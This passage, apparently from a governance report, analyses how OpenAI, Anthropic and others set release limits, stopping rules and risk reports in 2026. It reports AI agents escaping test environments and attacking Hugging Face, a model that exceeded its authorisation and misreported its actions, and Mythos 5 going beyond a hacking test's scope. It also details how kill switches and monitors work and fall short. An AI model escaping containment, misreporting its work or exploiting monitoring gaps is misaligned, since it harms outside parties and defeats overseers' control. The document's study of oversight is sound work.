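2. The group makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and its chair settles any disagreement.
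3. The chief executive or a designee decides, and accepts whatever risk remains. They may act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The framework forbids a release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the limit formally binds the chief executive. But the chief executive also decides whether the safeguards meet that limit, and can do so against the group's advice. The board applies its own view of acceptable risk only at the fourth step, case by case.

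The committee does sometimes slow a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had often asked for more information before its final review. The group describes this as using an authority to delay releases, but a request is weaker than an order, and Kolter's remark doesn't show what level of risk prompted the requests.

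The process also depends on the people who write the first reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They promptly send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, they had to tell both bodies before going ahead. The current policy doesn't include that condition, so directors could learn of a decision after it has taken effect.

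Risk Reports don't follow the release schedule, so a model may be released between two of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then approves the decision, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy sets no condition a model must meet before release. This is a slight overstatement, because the officer still has to approve relevant releases and releasing a model without the current minimum protections would break the policy. But if a model has those protections, the policy states no level of risk at which the officer must refuse, apart from a few promises that depend on competitors.

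Mowshowitz would require the board, the Trust, the chief executive and the officer all to approve any substantial increase in capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, suggests that the board should sign off on models above a certain level. Either change would let directors stop a release before it happens, but they would still have to decide each case from scratch unless they had already agreed how much risk to accept.

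Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go into general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Neither company ties the decision to a level of risk set by its board.

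### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are more dangerous together. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete duplicate files, and it also deletes the backups to save space. If it reports deleting only the duplicates, the user may not discover the loss until they need a backup.

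OpenAI's framework covers both faults. One way to argue that a model won't cause severe harm is to show that it follows instructions and rarely deceives anyone, and lying to a user is evidence against that. OpenAI may therefore have applied the framework to GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have used a separate company standard.

Much of the public account comes from the press. The Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and that it could do more complex work with less human help. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) repeats these details. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the model's failings to reporters. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* includes comments from two researchers. Fazl Barez,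 who studies AI governance at Oxford, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, agreed with the decision but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

It is also unclear who decided. Jain gave the reasons, but the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or a designee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attributes the decision to the company as a whole and doesn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee took part.

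The comparison with the previous model also leaves the standard uncertain. If OpenAI's rule was that a new model must behave no worse than the last one, it allows whatever risk the last one posed. GPT-6 Astra had sometimes attacked outside software projects in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. A rule against getting worse is useful, but it doesn't establish that the previous model's risk was acceptable.

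The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety, even when doing so is bad for business. It cancelled the model a day before its annual event for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. The episode is much weaker evidence that a limit forced the decision, because executives relying on their own judgement could have made the same one. Outsiders could tell the difference if OpenAI published the pass mark for each test before running it.

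Jackson thinks OpenAI was right but should not be the one to decide. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models inside the company, and its competitors have strong incentives to release theirs regardless. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it to pressure companies for other reasons.

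OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on these failings. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Whoever decides on the next version will need results from new tests as well as the old ones.

### When a rival is less careful

A developer may loosen a limit because a competitor has already made the world more dangerous. It then considers only marginal risk (the danger its model adds) rather than absolute risk (the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe).

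The invented developer's share is 0.0004, with 20 attempted biological attacks a year. If its model adds 0.005 to each attempt's chance of success, its safeguards can fail in at most 0.4% of attempts. If a rival then publishes an unprotected model that adds 0.004, an attacker who gets past the first developer's safeguards gains only another 0.001.

20 × 0.001 × *s* ≤ 0.0004

*s* ≤ 0.02

The safeguards may now fail in 2% of attempts, five times as often as before. The rival's model adds 0.08 successful attacks a year, so the total added risk to the public is about 200 times the developer's original share.

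This reasoning fails when every developer uses it. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with no safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make no difference, because attackers would use the other one. Together the models add 0.1 successful attacks a year, and neither company counts any of that increase.

Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also share information showing that its own safeguards remain stronger. OpenAI's framework doesn't require board approval for this change. The conditions apply only to a formal adjustment, not when the Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models in an ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient.

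Anthropic requires more people to agree when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total risk.

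This is the strongest role that either company gives its directors in an ordinary release. At JPMorgan, the executives who had set a limit could raise it themselves, whereas Anthropic's executives would need permission from people who don't run the company. However, the policy doesn't define "a major role", and the executives who want to go ahead also approve the report's account of their reasoning. The directors also have no stated maximum to compare the risk with.

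### Rewriting the limit

A company can also change the policy. OpenAI was preparing a rewrite in August, after Astra neared the Critical threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July. It must publish each version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

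Frequent changes to limits can be a sign that a company is learning. But the executives who apply the limits also propose the changes, and they may be under pressure to release a particular model. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by applying any looser limit only to models it hasn't begun to train. It could then correct a badly set limit without allowing the release of a model that had just exceeded it.

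Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, when version 3 replaced the commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models at acceptable levels with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the industry.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't show that a model is below a threshold | Treat the model as having passed it | Discuss in the Risk Report whether the model has passed it |
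| The required safeguards aren't ready | Use equally good temporary measures or withdraw the model, and pause training of comparable models if security is inadequate | No general duty to pause |
| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | Protect its weights against theft by states | Recommend this protection to the industry, and run ambitious security research projects |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic need not follow its recommendations to the industry |

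Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had. It also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work. It promises to report whether it meets these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

The older commitment always had an exception for competitors, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and would pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

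The rewrite therefore changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises more only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are, because the weaker requirement then applies instead of the stronger one.

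Appendix A of the new policy lists the promises that depend on competitors:

- Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model: it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument: Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost: Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

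"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now says it has met this threshold, so the first two promises may soon matter. Both also require strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic expects it will often lack.

Mowshowitz points out that the list leaves out the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. Since April, the policy has said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the list doesn't cover, but that promise still leaves Anthropic free to go ahead.

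### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had carried on. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

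Williams and Freund report as a further reason that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A policy with milder consequences may produce more honest assessments.

Whether a lone pause would increase risk depends on how others react. Suppose a careful developer's models pose a risk of 1% a year and everyone else's pose 4%, for a total of about 5%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to 4%. It returns to 5% only if the pause makes the other developers' risk rise by a quarter. If the pause persuades them to slow down, or a government to regulate them, the total falls below 4%. The argument against pausing alone also assumes that the developer is more careful than its competitors, and every developer has a motive to believe that about itself.

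OpenAI similarly argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. It proposes shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each successive limit on capability, but doesn't specify where the first limit should be. OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules. Since Anthropic also favours judgement by third parties, the dispute is mostly about what a company should do until a third party has that authority.

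Critics reply that a limit that moves with competitors is not a limit. Mowshowitz argues that the old safety levels were meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to keep its word when doing so became difficult, or at least admit that it hadn't. Anthropic now promises to make a strong argument, but it also judges whether that argument is strong. Mowshowitz also worries that a company with no commitment to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

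Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would bring public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while publishing a report that admits high risk will attract much less attention. A real pause would also have been a credible warning that could have prompted governments to act. They still came to view the change more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

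Some rules that refer to competitors still set a limit. OpenAI's clause, for example, requires it to stay more protective than the rival it cites, so it could not drop its safeguards entirely. But the result of such a rule changes whenever a competitor releases a model, so staff can't derive a stable safeguard requirement from it.

A board could instead set two limits, one on marginal risk and a higher one on absolute risk, and not raise the second in response to anything competitors do. Suppose the invented developer's board sets the absolute limit for biological misuse at 0.004 a year, ten times the marginal one. If a rival released an equally helpful, unprotected model, the marginal limit would no longer require any safeguards. The absolute limit would still require safeguards that work in at least 96% of attempts, since 20 × 0.005 × 0.04 = 0.004. The company would accept some competitive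 disadvantage, but its directors would know in advance the most risk they could be asked to accept.

### Evidence that would favour either side

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause work on its most capable models are an early test of Anthropic's argument. The argument would gain support if less careful competitors used the time to overtake OpenAI and customers and researchers moved to them for good, and lose support if competitors also slowed down or governments introduced binding rules. The day after OpenAI shelved the model, Barez saw "real momentum for a slowdown" among leading developers, but that was one researcher's impression.

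If Anthropic keeps meeting its recommendations for the industry while competitors do not, the change in wording will have mattered less than the critics fear. The critics' case would be stronger if Anthropic repeatedly reported a high absolute risk, cited its competitors and won approval every time. A refusal by the board or the Trust in such a case would show that someone can still stop a release.

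Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. Four months later, xAI removed its two numerical ceilings. The timing fits their prediction, but xAI may have had other reasons. A company citing the rewrite when it loosened a limit would be better evidence that they were right, and several companies keeping their limits despite the rewrite would suggest they were wrong.

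## Limits on training and internal use, and the conditions for stopping

By the time executives decide whether to release a model, the developer has trained it, tested it on dangerous tasks and often let staff work with it. The model could cause harm during this period, so the developer needs limits that apply before release. It also needs stop conditions, which require it to halt training, internal use or deployment already under way.

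### Harm before release

Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. The stolen model would lack the classifiers and account checks that protect the released version, and the thieves could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore requires security controls on a High model during development.

A model can also do harm during its own safety tests. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses to find out how much help an attacker could extract. The most dangerous version of a model may therefore exist only inside the company. In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked an outside system because a testing company made a configuration error. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among other companies with recent incidents.

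Internal use brings other dangers because employees give a model access to code, company systems and the internet. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, while one rated High for biology or AI research needs only security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers released models and applies to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the people and systems overseeing it.

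### What the stopping rules define

Most of the policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* commit the company to stopping development if dangerous capabilities emerge before it has suitable safeguards. To follow this commitment, staff need to know what triggers it, which work must stop and what would allow that work to restart.

OpenAI's rule applies at all three of its Critical thresholds.

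| Part of the rule | OpenAI's wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a Critical threshold | What to do while the tests are inconclusive |
| Scope | "halt further development" | Whether this covers only that model or also its successors, and whether safety tests and staff use may continue |
| Restart | Once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Who confirms this, and whether the standard has to be public |

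Read literally, the last part would let OpenAI restart as soon as someone had written the standard down, even if engineers had not yet met it. Another passage mostly prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as before release.

One of the triggers could also come very late. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. If OpenAI waited for three months at that pace, it would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to stop. The superhuman researcher test could give an earlier warning, but only if staff could agree on what counts as superhuman.

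Meta's 2025 framework called for stopping development of a model rated Critical if Meta could not reduce the risk, and for limiting access to a small number of experts. The rating depended on rivals' models, so a competitor's release could mean the rule no longer applied. Development could presumably resume once Meta found a way to reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, let the company pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, when a model reached a warning level before its protections were ready. The company's 2025 framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Both companies described their triggers in more detail than the conditions for resuming.

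### The Hugging Face attack and the first pause

OpenAI had to use its stopping rule in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

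The company then stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It reviewed these jobs one at a time and restarted those it judged safe. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

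On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which had played no part in the attack. The next day it announced this conclusion and the partial pause on Astra, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

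On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a longer interruption. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, but smaller runs and tests continued. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

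OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model. During testing, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

### The second pause

The next halt began on 20 September, after OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated and addressed the security gap, without claiming that its isolated environments were now impossible to breach.

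This time OpenAI found the problem itself and stopped much more of its work. But no Critical threshold triggered the halt, because the framework's rule depends on what a model can do, and this was a failure of containment.

The rule may not have triggered the first pause either. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as the announcement implies, the pause began no later than 4 August, two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Staff may have seen earlier signs of Astra's abilities, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the dates suggest that the attack contributed more to the first pause than the threshold did. A developer that writes stop conditions only for capabilities will have no rule for what to do when a model breaks out.

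### Whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it had specified a Critical standard before work resumed. By 18 August it had defined stronger requirements for isolating research jobs, restricting their network access and testing those barriers continuously, and it applied the strictest level to Astra. OpenAI says it restarted the large run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The rule doesn't oblige it to publish those requirements in full.

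However, OpenAI published these measures as steps it was taking, not as a standard for Critical models. Its framework has detailed standards only for High models, and on 28 September the company was still working on new rules. By then it had already restarted the large run, designated Astra as Critical and released the model.

Most likely, OpenAI had written internal requirements before it resumed work, but outsiders had no standard to check that work against. They can't tell whether the requirements were demanding enough, or whether OpenAI would have accepted weaker ones if the pause had lasted longer.

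It is also hard to say whether OpenAI ever halted "further development". Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August. On a strict reading, the rule allowed this because OpenAI did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. The company deserves credit for acting 25 days earlier, when it merely couldn't rule out the capability. After 1 September, continued work on Astra complied with the rule only if the internal requirements counted as a Critical standard. The run that restarted in August was for a future version of Astra, so whether it complied also depends on whether the rule covers a model's successors.

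By November OpenAI had also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. The framework has no threshold above Critical, so under its current text no further gain in hacking ability would trigger another halt.

### What OpenAI and its critics say

OpenAI presents the pauses as evidence that it will slow down when its protections fall behind. It says tightening security was very costly and delayed its research. Based on tests it ran afterwards, it also believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

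California uses the same fact against OpenAI. It alleges that the company deliberately removed protections while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. But if the public safeguards would have stopped the attack, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its customers' use of its models than on its own experiments. Testing a model without its refusals is a reason to isolate and monitor it more strictly than usual.

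California also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one attack, agents got administrator access to critical systems inside the company. Many of these cases may have been minor. OpenAI has published no rule on how serious an escape must be to stop training, so outsiders can't tell why the September escape led to an 11-day halt.

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic could show this, it would have a good reason to keep training, but OpenAI had also believed its test environment was secure. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping and that developers preferred to talk about "pacing" their work.

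### Permission to start or continue training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges each time models become more capable.

The fullest account of the process comes from Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

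1. The training team argues that the run is safe. It has to cover how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague from outside that team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the result. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
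4. If staff later find something that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, they activate a plan for pausing every related run.

Under the fourth step, if a particular argument fails, all the runs that relied on it must halt. The *Preparedness Framework* has no such rule. The veto is also stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, but the chief executive could still overrule it unless the rewritten framework forbids this.

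OpenAI was still introducing these guidelines when it published them. It ended the second pause three days later, so the guidelines may have had little influence on that restart.

### Permission for staff to use a model

A model and its safeguards now have to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. In research, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of the isolated environments. Before employees can use a model elsewhere in the company, testers check whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors detect when it doesn't.

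A model that passes the first review gets access to the internet and to company systems, which may give a misaligned model a better opportunity to do harm than public release would. OpenAI examines the alerts from internal use when it decides whether to release the model, so employees are in effect taking part in a trial. A developer could reduce the danger by starting with a few staff and low-risk tasks, and by setting in advance the number or severity of alerts at which it would return the model to research.

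### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has also built a central system, described in its *Control Room*, that tracks every research job using a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a monitor or a member of staff triggers a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and refuse. The delay arises because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, as the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 explains in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026).

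If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. This is a sensible precaution at OpenAI, whose agents have reportedly taken over some of its internal systems, because a model could not keep itself running just by disabling Control Room. In November, Control Room covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

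The 35 seconds needed to carry out a pause are only the last part of the delay. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, monitors aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. The decision could therefore take an hour, about 100 times as long as carrying it out, though that is still much shorter than the two and a half days of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since begun to pause a job automatically if its model reaches the internet, which is the clearest danger sign.

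This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. A company in a hurry would be tempted to save money by monitoring only its riskiest work. Before July, OpenAI did roughly this by not monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools.

Even an instant halt may come too late. If an agent has installed a program on somebody else's computer, the program may keep running after the agent stops.

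### Designing a stop condition

A good trigger is something staff can observe without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is. "The model reached the internet from a training environment" is one example, whereas "the model may be Critical" takes weeks of testing to settle. Capability triggers are still necessary because a developer would want to stop before the model escapes. OpenAI has proposed shared rules under which companies would judge whether a model had reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* adds that the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it isn't directly connected to any particular threat, so it would work better as a signal to begin careful testing than as a limit on risk.

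The developer also has to name who can stop the work. That person should have no stake in continuing, unlike Ina Drew at JPMorgan. It is safer to let the person on duty halt a run alone and to require several people to agree before it restarts. Staff will use that power only if a false alarm does them no harm. If the person on duty doesn't respond in time, the work should stop.

The developer should write a separate test for restarting before the pressure to resume builds up. Fixing the fault that caused a halt isn't enough, because the same environment may contain others like it. OpenAI closed the gaps it found after July, and a model found a different one in September. In a stricter test, people who did not design the repair would spend a fixed amount of effort trying to break out again, and the monitors would have to catch every successful attempt.

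Capability triggers also need a safety margin, because a model may keep improving while staff wait for test results. Suppose the invented developer considers a model too dangerous to train further without stronger protection once it scores 60% on a hacking test. The score rises by 2 percentage points a week. Staff run the test every four weeks, and they need one week to analyse the results and another to halt the run. In the worst case, the model reaches the limit just after one test and trains for six more weeks.

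Trigger = limit − weekly improvement × longest delay

Trigger = 60 − 2 × 6 = 48

Staff should therefore act at 48%. If the model improved twice as fast, they would have to act at 36%. Progress is rarely this steady, so the developer should use the fastest rate it considers plausible. Even that rate may be hard to predict, as Anthropic found with its sixfold margin.

A developer that can't predict the rate of improvement could pause the run at every test until the results arrive. The model would then improve only during the four weeks between tests, which would put the trigger at 52%. Testing every week as well would raise it to 58%. Each pause leaves expensive computers idle or moves them to other work, so the developer has to choose between paying for frequent pauses and stopping at a lower score.

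## Reporting the total back to the board and having outsiders check it

An AI developer's directors see few of the test results, alerts and pauses that staff deal with. To find out whether the company is staying within the risk they accepted, they need a regular report that adds up the remaining risk from every threat. The invented developer's staff might send its board this table, in chances per 10,000 a year:

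| Threat | Limit | Last report | This report | Breaches since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | A filter was off for a week |
| Misalignment | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | None |
| Threats nobody has identified | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 9 | One |

The company is within every limit, but its total risk has risen by 2 in 10,000. If the same increases happen again, biological misuse and cyberattack will both exceed their limits and the total will reach 11 in 10,000. The directors would have no warning of this if the report listed only four passes.

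The estimates may also be wrong. Suppose staff estimate that each of the three identified threats is exactly at its limit, but each estimate has a 10% chance of being ten times too low. The expected risk from each threat is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 times its limit. With the reserve, the expected total is about 18 in 10,000, nearly twice what the board accepted, even though every estimate was within its limit. The board should therefore ask for averages that allow for such errors, not just the staff's best guesses.

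The report should include breaches even after staff have fixed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably much less likely than strangers to be planning an attack, but even a small gap can push the failure rate over the limit. Suppose the invented developer's safeguards normally fail in 0.2% of attempts, and 1 in 200 attempts comes through a channel that has no filter for 11 months of the year. The average failure rate for the year is then about 0.66%, above the permitted 0.4%.

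### What Anthropic's Risk Reports contain

Anthropic publishes something close to this kind of report. It issued its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second, which runs to 186 pages, on 14 August. Under Anthropic's policy, each report must include:

- evidence about what each covered model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the absolute risk that remains from each threat model
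- an overall assessment of risk, and whether the benefits justify it
- noteworthy changes and lapses in safeguards since the last report
- decisions to use models internally that no earlier report covered, and whether they still look reasonable

The directors therefore learn about changes, breaches and overall risk, but not how close the company is to a limit, because the policy sets no maximum. The policy also doesn't explain how staff should combine the separate risks into an overall assessment.

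The requirement to report lapses has already proved useful, since Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in its August report. The gap was already open, but unnoticed, when the company published its February report, so that report overstated the strength of its safeguards.

Each report describes Anthropic's models on a date up to 30 days before publication. In August the company used all 30 days, so that report covers its models as of 15 July. Anthropic's promise to publish a separate analysis between reports covers internal models as well as releases. The company has 30 days to publish that analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has analysed.

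The promise doesn't cover new evidence about a model that Anthropic has already analysed. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, ten weeks after the Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may hear about such evidence sooner, because the policy commits Anthropic to briefing the Trust regularly and updating the board every quarter on possible breaches of the policy.

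### How Anthropic reached "low"

The August report covers four threat models. A commentary with the title *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares the ratings with February's.

- Misalignment in high-stakes settings: "low", up from "very low".
- Automated research: "low". The commentary calls this unchanged, although METR gives the original February verdict as "very low". Models now score too highly on Anthropic's best tests for the results to be informative, and the company wrote that it was "less confident" that it had not reached its threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).
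- Known chemical and biological weapons: no higher than "low", but worse than Anthropic had believed in February, because of the contractor gap.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons: no change in the rating, though a single word can't convey estimates that run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50.

Anthropic gives its most formal argument for misalignment. It considers three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Mowshowitz sets out how the company breaks down the risk from each kind:

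Risk = *P* × *H* × *U*

Here *P* is the chance that this kind of misalignment exists, *H* is the harm to expect if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Adding the results for the three kinds gives the total. Anthropic supports its estimate with eight claims, in slightly simplified wording:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to hide what they are thinking or doing.
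2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects many situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that affects many situations.
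7. The list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic thought these claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the uncertainty to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Raising a risk rating when the evidence becomes less reliable is good practice, because a company that waited for proof of greater risk would often act too late.

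The total depends heavily on which probabilities the words stand for. Suppose "very unlikely" in the third claim means 1%, and "somewhat likely" in the sixth means 60%. The chance that such misalignment exists and safeguards don't contain it is then 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. The invented developer allows a 0.03% risk of catastrophe a year from misalignment, so it could accept this only if fewer than about 1 in 13 such cases led to a catastrophe. It would need to argue that the model wasn't capable enough to cause one or wouldn't try to.

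Several of the other claims depend on the first. Anthropic's monitors and tests work best on models that can't hide their reasoning, and the company acknowledges that those claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. A single mistake could therefore invalidate several of the eight claims at once, just as one flood disabled several safeguards at Fukushima.
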